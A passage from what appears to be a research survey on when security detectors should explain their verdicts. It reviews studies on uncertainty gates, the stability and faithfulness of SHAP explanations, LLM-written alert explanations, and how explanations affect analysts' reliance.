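Experiments on other kinds of data support parts of this. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that ordinary confidence was better for finding mistakes on familiar images, while disagreement was more informative about unfamiliar ones. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measured uncertainty by making small changes to a model's parameters and reported that this can fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes.

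Yumlembam and colleagues compared these measures for finding a malware detector's errors. On familiar programs, a threshold on calibrated probability accepted 96 of 1,496 wrong verdicts. The best threshold on the neural networks' uncertainty accepted 233 and also accepted fewer correct verdicts. The results for packed programs are less clear. The conformal rules in the table accept a verdict only if it is not too unusual compared with known examples of the same class.

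| Rule for accepting a verdict | Errors accepted | Correct verdicts accepted | Accepted verdicts that were wrong | Missed malware accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 87,881 | 223,833 | 28.2% | 2,000 |
| Low disagreement | 31,550 | 124,060 | 20.3% | 159 |
| Low total uncertainty | 21,284 | 92,168 | 18.8% | 89 |
| Conformal rule with probability | 20,037 | 111,811 | 15.2% | 39 |
| Conformal rule with average entropy | 14,157 | 76,826 | 15.6% | 142 |

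Yumlembam and colleagues recommend the last type of rule because it accepts the fewest errors. It accepts 29% fewer errors than the conformal rule with probability, but also 31% fewer correct verdicts, so the verdicts it accepts are no more reliable. It also lets through 142 pieces of missed malware instead of 39. Average entropy measures ambiguity rather than disagreement, so the result is not evidence that disagreement finds errors better. Ensembles also require more computation, and *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes the computation needed to run such methods on raw program files as massive.

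Herzog and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing an explanation gate under drift. They ranked each month's new apps by 16 measures of uncertainty, including ordinary confidence, distance from known classes and conformal scores, and counted how many of the detector's errors were among the 400 most uncertain apps. Those 400 contained between 17.2% and 30.6% of the errors, depending on the measure, compared with an average of 11.7% for 400 apps chosen at random. A gate that explained only those 400 apps would have left at least 69% of the errors unexplained.

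## Are explanations reliable for the cases the gate selects?

Events that are hard for a detector to classify may also be the hardest to explain well, and designers disagree about whether to explain them. Tolay's band and the cloud pipeline's confidence floor trigger explanations when the detector is uncertain. When computing time is short, Mikriukov and colleagues propose explaining only the events that a model classifies fairly confidently, because explanations of uncertain predictions are fragile and may mislead. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, also withhold explanations where a model lacks relevant training data.

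The disagreement is mostly about two properties, stability and faithfulness. An explanation is stable if a trivial change to the event barely changes the explanation. It is faithful if the features it lists are the ones that affected the score. If the port-21 flow had lasted 3 microseconds instead of 2, and the top feature in its explanation had changed from the packet rate to the port, an analyst would have good reason to distrust both explanations.

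### Measuring stability

Mikriukov and colleagues used five datasets, none of which concerns security. Four are public and tabular. Wine Quality has chemical measurements of good and poor wines, Dry Bean and Rice have the dimensions of different varieties, and Ecoli has data on where proteins sit in a bacterium. The fifth has photographs of tomato leaves.

They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two boosted-tree models (LightGBM and CatBoost) on the tabular data, and another neural network on the photographs. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance among several predictions for the same record. The predictions came from the forest's 100 trees, 20 retrained copies of the logistic regression, or repeated runs of a neural network. For the boosted-tree models, they took the estimate from a separate random forest.

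They then altered the records and explained them again. The alterations added random noise, replaced values with the median as if they were missing, or swapped values between records. For the tabular neural network, they also used three algorithms that search for small changes that disrupt a prediction.

Kendall's tau measures how far the ranking of the features changed. It takes every pair of features and checks whether the two are still in the same order:

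τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five features make ten pairs. If only the top two features swap places, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

Tau gives a swap between two trivial features the same weight as a swap at the top of the list. The rankings also use only the size of each contribution, not its sign. If a feature went from raising the score to lowering it by the same amount, tau would stay at 1, even though an analyst would read the two explanations very differently.

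In the first comparison, average uncertainty usually rose and average stability fell as the alterations grew stronger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because heavy noise would tend to raise uncertainty and reduce stability even if uncertainty couldn't predict which individual explanations were unstable. The perfect negative correlation on the tomato photographs has the same limitation, since it is calculated from averages at seven noise levels.

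A better test kept the noise the same for every record. Mikriukov and colleagues divided the Wine Quality, Dry Bean and Rice records into thirds of low, medium and high uncertainty, and picked 50 from each. They explained the random forest's predictions with SHAP before and after adding noise. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, explanations were most stable for the low group, slightly less stable for the medium group, and far less stable for the high group.

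### What withholding half the explanations achieves

Mikriukov and colleagues next mixed ten noise levels and withheld explanations for the more uncertain half of the records. The table gives the average τ. The TreeSHAP columns are for a random forest and the LIME columns are for a neural network, so differences between the methods may come partly from the models.

| Dataset | TreeSHAP, all records | TreeSHAP, less uncertain half | LIME, all records | LIME, less uncertain half |
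|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

The largest gain was for TreeSHAP on Dry Bean, from 0.821 to 0.937. The dataset's 16 features make 120 pairs, of which about 4 changed order instead of 11. With LIME on Wine Quality, the remaining explanations were slightly less stable than the full set, and withholding 70% instead of 50% lowered the average a little further, to 0.722.

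Averages for the explanations that remain don't show what the withheld ones were like. Mikriukov and colleagues count an explanation as stable if τ is at least 0.7, and report how many stable explanations remain at each level of withholding. The next table shows shares calculated from those figures for the random forest with SHAP.

| Share of explanations that were stable | Wine Quality | Dry Bean | Rice |
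|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Less uncertain half | 74% | 99.6% | 100% |
| More uncertain half | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Most uncertain tenth | 62% | 11% | 33% |

In every dataset, more than half of the explanations for the more uncertain half of cases were stable, so withholding them all discards many that an analyst could have used. For the most uncertain tenth of cases, only about one in nine explanations was stable on Dry Bean, while on Wine Quality they were nearly as stable as the average.

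Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak results on Wine Quality to noisy labels, since people disagree about which wines are good. The forest's uncertainty was moderate for most wines, so it did little to distinguish them. On Dry Bean, its uncertainty was low for most records and very high for a few. Tolay's XGBoost also gave nearly all events scores close to 0 or 1. If its explanations behave like the forest's on Dry Bean, a narrow band would select the events with the least stable explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this on security data.

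Mixing noise levels probably exaggerates the contrast. Mikriukov and colleagues measured uncertainty on the altered records, so the most uncertain tenth probably includes many of the most heavily altered ones, whose explanations were more likely to change. But the mixing can't explain the whole effect, because the high-uncertainty group was also the least stable when every group had the same noise level.

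### Faithfulness is harder to establish

To test faithfulness, Mikriukov and colleagues replaced each record's top one to five features with their median values and measured how far the prediction moved in log-odds. Predictions moved much further for low-uncertainty records than for high-uncertainty ones. They conclude that SHAP found the important features only in the low-uncertainty records.

The reason may be simpler. Replacing features with typical values tends to pull a score towards the average, and an extreme score starts further away. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is a change of 2.4 in log-odds, compared with 0.4 for a fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Replacing the top features might therefore shift a middling score only slightly, even if the explanation is accurate. A fairer test would compare this shift with the shift from replacing randomly chosen features of the same record.

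Another experiment added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the models, and measured how much of each attribution went to the real features. For high-uncertainty records, more of the attribution went to the random columns. But a model can mistakenly learn to use random columns, and an explanation that lists them is then faithful to the model. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the predictions more than the quality of the explanations.

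*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much the result of a faithfulness test can depend on the comparison used. The detectors are language models that score each worker's day in a simulated company's activity logs, and the explanations are patterns of neuron activity that are stronger on days of misuse. Angdembay removed these patterns inside the model and compared the change in the score with the change caused by a control edit, which was as similar as possible but left the patterns in place.

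Researchers have two standard ways of measuring how similar two such edits are, and the choice between them can change which control is used. In 33 of 34 runs, shifting one measure towards an unfavourable alternative by at most 18% of the gap between the two standard measures removed at least 58% of the difference between removal and control, or reversed it. A small change in how similarity is measured can therefore determine whether an explanation passes. Angdembay did not compare uncertain days with confident ones, so the study can't show which way a gate should work.

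### Distance from 0.5 is a different measure

The uncertainty in Mikriukov and colleagues' experiments is epistemic. A band from 0.40 to 0.60 selects alerts by how close their scores are to 0.5, so the experiments' results don't automatically apply to it.

In a random forest, the two measures can be almost the same. If every tree gives either 0 or 1, and a share p of the trees gives 1, the forest's score is p and the variance among its trees is p(1 − p). This variance is highest at p = 0.5 and falls steadily on either side, so both measures rank events identically. Real trees also give values in between, so the rankings match less closely. XGBoost doesn't average separate predictions, so this relationship doesn't apply to it.

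In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether confidence, measured as distance from 0.5, separates good explanations from poor ones. They counted an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible. A plausible explanation gave suitable weight to features that experts consider relevant or irrelevant. They then measured how often a good explanation came with higher confidence than a poor one, which would happen half the time by chance.

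The result was 0.62 on breast cancer surgery data and 0.58 on income data. On data for distinguishing sleep from waking, it was 0.24, so good explanations usually came with lower confidence. In these tests, a program judged plausibility from lists of relevant and irrelevant features. Stradiotti and colleagues also asked football followers to rate 1,050 explanations of the predicted chance that a shot would score. The result there was 0.46, about the same as guessing.

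This is consistent with the stability experiments because the definitions of quality differ. A model can be confident because it relies on a feature that any expert would consider irrelevant. SHAP may show that reliance faithfully and stably, but the explanation still looks wrong to the expert.

Stradiotti and colleagues also trained a program to identify poor explanations from the attributions and their measured faithfulness and stability. It identified them better than confidence did on every dataset, scoring from 0.67 to 0.99, and 0.64 in the football study. But the program needs people to label example explanations, and it can judge an explanation only after another program has computed it. It could therefore spare analysts some bad explanations, but it wouldn't reduce the time spent computing them.

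### Ambiguous and unfamiliar events need different treatment

A band near 0.5 doesn't separate ambiguous events from those on which several models disagree, but Zhu and colleagues would treat the two differently.

They would withhold the explanation where models disagree strongly, and report a lack of training instead. For an ambiguous event, they would give a counterfactual, an example of what would have changed the verdict. They use the nearest training record from another class. If the detector called the port-21 flow an attack, the counterfactual might be a harmless backup connection that differs only in its duration and packet count. An analyst could then check whether a backup was running. They would use feature attribution for events with little uncertainty of either kind.

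The evidence for this scheme comes from ten small tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. Zhu and colleagues measured ambiguity in three ways and set aside the 30% of records with the most epistemic uncertainty. In 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and measure, more ambiguous records tended to have less stable SHAP explanations. Most correlations were below 0.5, so ambiguity is only a rough guide to which explanations to trust.

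They also found that ambiguous records usually had closer counterfactuals. This partly follows from what makes a record ambiguous, because where classes mix, a record of another class is usually close by. The case for withholding explanations of unfamiliar events rests largely on examples, such as an outlier in a dataset of glass samples that its two top-ranked features described poorly. The reasoning is sensible, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions without such explanations.

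### A costlier explanation, or none

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest two uses for their uncertainty estimate. When every event must have an explanation, a system could use a method that needs little compute for the certain events and a more thorough, compute-intensive method for the uncertain ones. When there isn't enough compute for that, it could skip the uncertain events, which produces the savings in their cost formula. Their stability results are relevant to skipping, but don't measure whether a more thorough method would improve the explanations of uncertain events.

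Extra computing helps when a quick explanation is a poor approximation, but it can't fix instability that comes from the model itself. TreeSHAP calculates a tree model's feature contributions exactly, yet its explanations of uncertain records were still unstable, because a small change in a record sends it down different branches of the forest. A slower method that calculated the same contributions would give the same unstable explanations.

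*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) addresses that case. Its fast explainer is a model trained to predict SHAP values in one step. The predictions are usually close, but for one lukewarm pizza review that a classifier labelled negative, the explainer missed "not amazing" and wrongly picked out "Better than".

The method finds likely failures in one of two ways. It can train several fast explainers with different random starting points and measure how much their attributions vary, or it can train another model to predict the fast explainer's error. A designer chooses the share of events that will keep the fast explanation. The rest get a weighted average:

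explanation = λ × fast attribution + (1 − λ) × sampled attribution.

The sampled attribution comes from running the classifier many times with different features removed. λ is the weight on the fast explainer's attribution in the average, and it depends on how uncertain the explainer is. The method sets λ on separate data to bring the average as close as possible to a more accurate reference. If the fast explainer gives a feature +0.10, the sampled attribution is +0.20 and λ is 0.25, the result is +0.175.

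Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on two tabular and two text datasets. For the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the fast explainer's mean squared error was 0.003 instead of 0.014 on the income data, and 0.07 instead of 0.11 on the reviews. Improving only the most uncertain 20% of explanations made the worst ones noticeably better on all four datasets.

The saving could be large for a detector whose sampled explanation takes many model runs. One version of the sampling method needs 12 runs per feature plus one, or 469 for the 39 features in Tolay's dataset. If every event gets the fast explanation and 20% also get the sampled one, the average is about 95 runs per event, plus the computation needed to estimate the uncertainty.

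This gate uses the *explainer's* uncertainty to choose between a fast explanation and a slower one, so every event still gets an explanation. Even an attack that the detector confidently missed could get the slower one, if the fast explainer was uncertain about it. The gate would be of little use with XGBoost and TreeSHAP, because TreeSHAP already computes exact values quickly.

Another way to check an explanation is to see whether other models give similar reasons for the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on this agreement. A fifth model agreed with the first four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time, barely more than chance, when it was below 0.5. The paper recommends reporting explanations that score above 0.7 and flagging those below 0.5 as uncertain. Computing the score requires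 explanations from several models, which multiplies the work that a gate is supposed to reduce.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can explain a false alarm fluently, which may make the alarm more convincing. *Should LLMs Explain Every Time-Series Alert?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, therefore examines which alerts should get an explanation. It tests three signals from the detector: how extreme the score is, how far it exceeds the alarm threshold, and whether the evidence is concentrated in a few variables.

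On SMD, a dataset of server measurements, 12.5% of all alerts were real. A strict rule selected only 1.1%, and 51.2% of the alerts it selected were real. If the 1.1% is a share of all alerts, then out of 10,000 alerts the rule would select 110 for explanation, 56 of them real, and leave 1,194 real alerts unexplained.

Even this improvement was unreliable, and a rule that works well on some servers may do almost nothing on others. Across five ways of dividing the servers between validation and test data, on average 16.9% of the selected alerts were real, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. The best division reached 36.5%.

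The paper also tested four models from DeepSeek and Qwen at deciding whether an alert deserved an explanation. The models approved too many alerts, and their decisions changed with the wording of the prompt. The detector's own signals worked better as a gate, but were still weak. These results concern whether the alerts were real, and a language model can still explain a real alert incorrectly.

Sivalingam, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Time Series Explanations*, measured that kind of mistake. They gave language models artificial series of numbers and asked questions such as whether there was a spike and how large it was. Human experts graded the answers. In a test of three small models on seven types of question, accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.96:

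| Pattern in the data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump in level | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Single spike | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Drop within a seasonal cycle | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Different averages in the two halves | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Largest of several spikes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Change in variability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In one failure, the series became steadier at about step 45. Qwen detected the change but placed it at step 34 and gave no figures for the variability before and after. A hurried analyst could easily accept the answer because its general description is right.

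An expanded version tests six models on ten question types, and the best model gave fully correct explanations only 36% of the time. Qwen 3 8B fell to 36% from 64% in the earlier version. The three new question types can't explain the whole drop, because scoring zero on all of them would still have left it at about 45%, so the grading or the answers must also have changed. The models are small or old, and the best current ones would probably do much better, but small models are still relevant to teams that can't send their data to an outside service.

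The models were often better at judging explanations than at writing them. Qwen never wrote a correct explanation of a change in variability, but it picked the correct explanation from three options 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A second call to a language model could therefore catch some bad explanations, at additional cost.

#### Give the model less to work out

Language models do better when another program has already done the analysis. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026), a set of detectors decides whether an unusual industrial reading comes from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A local language model then puts the decision into words. Simple rules check that the explanation names the same cause, uses only numbers from the evidence and recommends a suitable next step. If it fails, the operator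 sees a standard text instead.

Of 1,300 explanations of simulated incidents, 1,296 passed. The four that failed were missing brackets in the output format, and all concerned incidents whose cause the detectors had left undetermined. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The detectors identified the cause correctly in 90% of cases. When the language models had to identify it themselves, they were right in 47% to 59% of cases when given the detectors' evidence and 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings.

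An explanation can pass the rules without being useful. Only 14% of the smallest model's explanations included a measurement from the evidence, and of the ten that Klymenko rated, eight only restated what the cause meant. The largest model's explanations included one 65% of the time, but each took about 15 seconds to generate, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest model.

### What each gate is good for

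Explaining uncertain events makes sense when an analyst will investigate them anyway. The analyst can treat the listed features as leads and check them against the original records, so an unstable list may waste some time but need not determine the analyst's conclusion. The system should also show whether an event is ambiguous or unfamiliar, because comparing it with a similar benign event may help if it is ambiguous, while a warning is less misleading if it is unfamiliar.

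Withholding those explanations makes more sense when people will rely on the text without checking it, for example in a customer report or in the recorded reason for automatically blocking a connection. The system should still pass the uncertain event to a person with the original record, because closing the alert would leave the least certain verdicts with the least scrutiny.

However, a gate that explains only confident verdicts may save very little. In Tolay's balanced test, more than 99.5% of events scored outside the 0.40–0.60 band, so explaining only those events would save less than 0.5% of the work. The gate would include most of the missed attacks, but only because it would include nearly every event. Explaining only strong alerts, as in the time-series audit, would save far more work but leave every missed attack unexplained.

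## Would an explanation have exposed a confident error?

Tolay's uncertain band leaves nearly all of XGBoost's missed attacks without an explanation. That is a loss only if an explanation would have helped someone. If the system had produced a SHAP list for the stolen-password event, which scored 0.03, an analyst who read it would have learned why the detector classified the event as ordinary traffic, and might well have accepted that classification.

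### What an attribution can show

A faithful attribution lists the detector's reasons, and a bad reason is sometimes easy to spot. The table gives invented attributions for two attacks that a detector missed, giving both the same score.

| Contribution | Intruder copying files with a stolen password | Malware fetching instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Destination port 443 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
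| Duration | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Bytes sent | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Time-to-live value | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| All other features together | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Detector score | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Port 443 carries encrypted web traffic, so the list for the stolen password looks like the list for any harmless web connection. The malware's list is stranger because it includes time-to-live, a counter in each packet whose starting value depends mostly on the sender's operating system. An engineer would see that the detector treats one operating system as almost enough evidence that an event is harmless. That fault is worth fixing, but it doesn't show that this event is an attack, because most traffic with the same value is presumably harmless.

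TreeSHAP computes attributions only from the event's features and the detector's trees, so if an intruder's connection and an employee's connection have identical features, they get identical attributions. An attribution therefore cannot expose an error that arises because the record lacks the decisive fact, such as who typed the password. At best, it helps to distinguish events that have the same score but different features.

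Even then, the analyst has to know what a normal list looks like.

### Comparing an event with past mistakes

Mia, Islam and colleagues (2024) tried to make that comparison in *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection*. They trained XGBoost detectors on the public datasets CICIoT2023 (which Tolay also used), NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 and HIKARI-2021. They then sorted the test verdicts into detected attacks, false alarms, correct benign verdicts and missed attacks, and averaged the SHAP values in each group.

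When the detector classifies a new event as benign, the analyst gets two bar charts of up to 20 features. One overlays the event's feature contributions on the average for correct benign verdicts, and the other overlays them on the average for missed attacks. If the bars overlap more with the missed attacks, the analyst treats the event as an attack. For alerts, the charts use the averages for detected attacks and false alarms instead. If the charts are unclear, the analyst accepts the verdict when the detector's confidence is at least 0.90.

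A computer science graduate student acted as the analyst and judged 300 verdicts, 90 of them wrong. The student identified 30 of 48 false alarms and 26 of 42 missed attacks, and wrongly rejected 3 of the 210 correct verdicts.

That result is good for errors in general but much weaker for confident ones. Mia and colleagues also report how confident the detectors were when they were wrong. The next table shows those shares, which cover all errors in each test set, beside the student's results.

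| Dataset and type of error | Errors with confidence of 0.70 or more | Errors with confidence of 0.90 or more | Student identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021, missed attacks | 25% | 17% | 12 of 12 |
| CICIoT2023, false alarms | 37% | 9% | 13 of 15 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, false alarms | 54% | 20% | 11 of 15 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, missed attacks | 68% | 21% | 9 of 15 |
| CICIoT2023, missed attacks | 85% | 58% | 5 of 15 |
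| HIKARI-2021, false alarms | 92% | 30% | 6 of 18 |

The student found fewer errors in groups where a larger share of the errors had a confidence of at least 0.70, apart from a tie at the bottom. Six small groups aren't enough to establish a general rule, but the method makes this pattern more likely, because analysts who follow it trust a confident verdict whenever the charts are unclear. The published examples of exposed errors had confidences of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.69.

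The highest score, which was perfect, also deserves less weight. The HIKARI test set contained only 12 missed attacks, so the student apparently compared each one with an average that included it.

Nobody gave a second student the confidence without the charts, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. On CICIoT2023, a rule that rejects every verdict with a confidence below 0.90 would catch 91% of false alarms and 42% of missed attacks, while rejecting fewer than 2% of correct verdicts of either kind. With both the confidence and the charts, the student caught 87% and 33%. On NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, the rule would catch about 80% of both types of error but reject up to 6% of correct verdicts. The student caught 73% and 60%. The charts seem to have added little or nothing on these two datasets. They probably helped on HIKARI, where the rule would reject more than half of the correctly detected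 attacks, whereas the student found a third of the false alarms without rejecting any correct verdict.

Because attacks are rare, the method would also produce far more false alarms than discoveries. Suppose a million events include 100 attacks and the detector misses three. An analyst as good as the student would find about two of the three. The student wrongly suspected one of 105 correct benign verdicts, and at that rate the analyst would also suspect about 9,500 harmless events. One mistake is too little data for a reliable estimate, but even a rate ten times lower would give 950. Looking at the charts for all million events, at five seconds each, would take nearly 1,400 hours.

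### Programs that check the explanations

A program could examine the explanations instead. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) presents one for networks that connect solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles to the power grid. The detector uses LightGBM, and the program checks one explanation of each alert against another by comparing the decision rule it extracts from the model with the SHAP values.

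The comparison produces a consistency score from three components:

- **Overlap:** how many features appear both in the rule and among the top SHAP features.
- **Direction:** whether the SHAP contributions point the way that the rule implies.
- **Coverage:** how much of the total SHAP importance belongs to the shared features.

An alert with a score of at least 50% counts as verified. The program marks the others as unverified, for an analyst to review.

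A seven-minute simulation produced 121 malicious events, including denial-of-service and replay attacks. The average consistency was 44.6%, and 54.5% of alerts passed. Computing the SHAP values took 14.5 milliseconds per alert.

Popoola and colleagues don't report whether the unverified alerts were wrong more often than the verified ones, but any difference was probably small. In earlier tests, more than 99% of the detector's alerts were correct. At that rate, about one of the 121 alerts would be a false alarm. If so, nearly all of the 55 or so unverified alerts were real attacks, and an analyst who treated "unverified" as a sign of error would almost always have been wrong.

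The check compares two descriptions of the same model, the rule and the SHAP values, and neither shows whether the event was an attack. If the detector relies on an irrelevant feature, both may include that feature, and a false alarm can pass the check. A correct alert can fail because LightGBM adds up many trees, and a short rule may leave out much of what they do. The program checks only alerts, so it never examines missed attacks.

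#### Learning from known errors

Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a second model on an XGBoost detector's actual mistakes to predict whether a given verdict is wrong. One version receives the detector's input features and their SHAP values, while another receives the same features and the detector's class probabilities, but no explanation. They compared both versions with a plain confidence measure, the gap between the detector's two highest class probabilities.

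The table shows how many wrong verdicts each method caught when allowed to flag 5% of the correct ones. The last two rows show a different test, in which the methods had to flag attacks absent from the detector's training data while flagging 5% of known traffic.

| Test | Plain confidence | Second model with probabilities | Second model with SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, CIC-IDS2017 | 40.1% | 50.9% | 53.6% |
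| Wrong verdicts, ACI-IoT-2023 | 52.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| Unknown attacks, CIC-IDS2017 | 21.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Unknown attacks, ACI-IoT-2023 | 43.5% | 48.9% | 59.0% |

The second model finds clearly more wrong verdicts on CIC-IDS2017 than plain confidence does, but most of the gain doesn't come from the explanation. Suppose 31 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, consistent with the 96.9% accuracy Tran and colleagues report for their main detector on that dataset. Plain confidence would find about 12 of the errors, the second model with probabilities about 16, and the second model with SHAP values about 17. Each method would also flag about 48 correct verdicts.

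One would expect a small difference, because the SHAP values are computed from the features and the detector, and the second model already has the features. The values may make its task easier, but they add no information about the event.

The results for unknown attacks are mixed. SHAP values helped considerably with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server with many slow connections. On CIC-IDS2017, where the unknown attacks were other denial-of-service attacks, both second models did worse than plain confidence at the 5% setting. (Over all possible settings, the version with SHAP values ranked the unknown attacks slightly better than the other methods did.)

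A system that skips explanations for confident events can't use this second model, which needs SHAP values for every event it judges. It could use the version with probabilities instead and catch perhaps one fewer error per thousand verdicts. An analyst would learn little from these particular explanations anyway, because the detector works on 12 numbers that a neural network distils from each packet's contents, and a large contribution from the seventh number, for example, means nothing to a reader.

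Tran and colleagues don't separate confident errors from uncertain ones, so a band might have selected some of the errors that the second model found.

### Thirty explanations of false readings

A language model has general knowledge that SHAP lacks, so it could in principle detect that something about an event makes no sense. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this outside security. Their system tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, a language model receives the previous estimate of demand, the new reading, the updated estimate and the forecast, and writes one sentence explaining the system's action.

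For ten steps in a row, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand reading, which gradually pushed the system's estimate off by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each explained all ten steps. None of the 30 explanations pointed out a discrepancy, questioned the reading or recommended a check, any of which would have counted as a warning.

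At the tenth step, the true demand was 52,180 megawatts, the false reading was 52,780 and the forecast was 52,300. GPT-4o's explanation called the increase in generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". The explanation fits the numbers GPT-4o received, but it is wrong about the grid because GPT-4o, like the system, relied on the false reading.

Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one size of false reading, 600 megawatts, which is about one and a half times the system's ordinary error of 403. They also didn't check whether a simple statistical test would have detected it. If no reasonable test could, we can learn little about language models from the 30 explanations that didn't mention the false reading.

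The prompt also discouraged checking. It ended with "Focus on the practical grid implications, not the math" and gave the model one step at a time, so the model never saw the run of high readings. The 30 explanations all concern a single ten-step attack, so they are much weaker evidence than explanations of 30 separate attacks would be. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models might do better. No operators took part, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have misled anyone.

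In a second test, Raval and colleagues picked 20 cases for each language model in which the system changed generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner had rated an opposite change as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. But the prompt asked why the system had chosen the action, so a justification is a reasonable answer. The actions were also small, at most 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000.

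The wording matters for security because explanation prompts such as Houssel and colleagues' have the same form. For a missed attack, such a prompt would include the detector's benign verdict and a request to explain it, which encourages the language model to give a harmless explanation. Raval and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence justifies the action, or supplying a second, independent measurement, but they tested neither. For the stolen password, a second measurement might be a record of where the employee usually logs in. With only the flow record, even an excellent language model would have little reason to suspect an attack.

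### What explanations do to people's decisions

An explanation that contains a clue to an error helps only if it changes the reader's mind. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task alone or accepting the answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI.

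In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations. Easier-to-follow explanations and higher pay for correct answers each reduced that number further.

By this reasoning, an explanation should help an analyst if it makes the alert quicker to check. For example, an analyst can check "This account has never logged in from this address before" against the login history in seconds. A list of 39 feature contributions may take longer to interpret than the original record.

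#### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heat map of the most important parts of the image.

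| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy improved because of the AI's answer, which didn't raise their confidence. If the AI missed an attack and an analyst reacted to its explanation in the same way, the analyst would close the case more confidently.

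In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups worked on similar puzzles, and four of the groups had help from an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

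Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the person's answer otherwise, much like a gate that sends only uncertain cases to people. In the group that saw probabilities, this rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The group had 20 people who answered ten puzzles each, so the rule would have added 23 correct answers where the AI was right and lost five where people had caught its mistake. That is an excellent trade if all errors matter equally, but a bad one if each lost catch is a missed attack ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

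In their third experiment, explanations had the opposite effect. Eighty people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. With only the AI's answer, people were right 48.5% of the time and corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors. With a language model's explanation, they were right 72.5% of the time and corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors. They also accepted more of its correct answers.

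The difference between the tasks may be due to how much the reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. A flow record often lacks the fact that would show whether an alert is correct. Explanations may therefore work better for an email or a suspicious script, which an analyst can read in full, than for a summary of network traffic. This is a guess, since none of the three experiments involved security.

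#### Explanations that replace the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing confident errors, because they varied the AI's certainty as well as its correctness. They asked 208 crowdworkers to judge eight claims with an AI's help. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could click to open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

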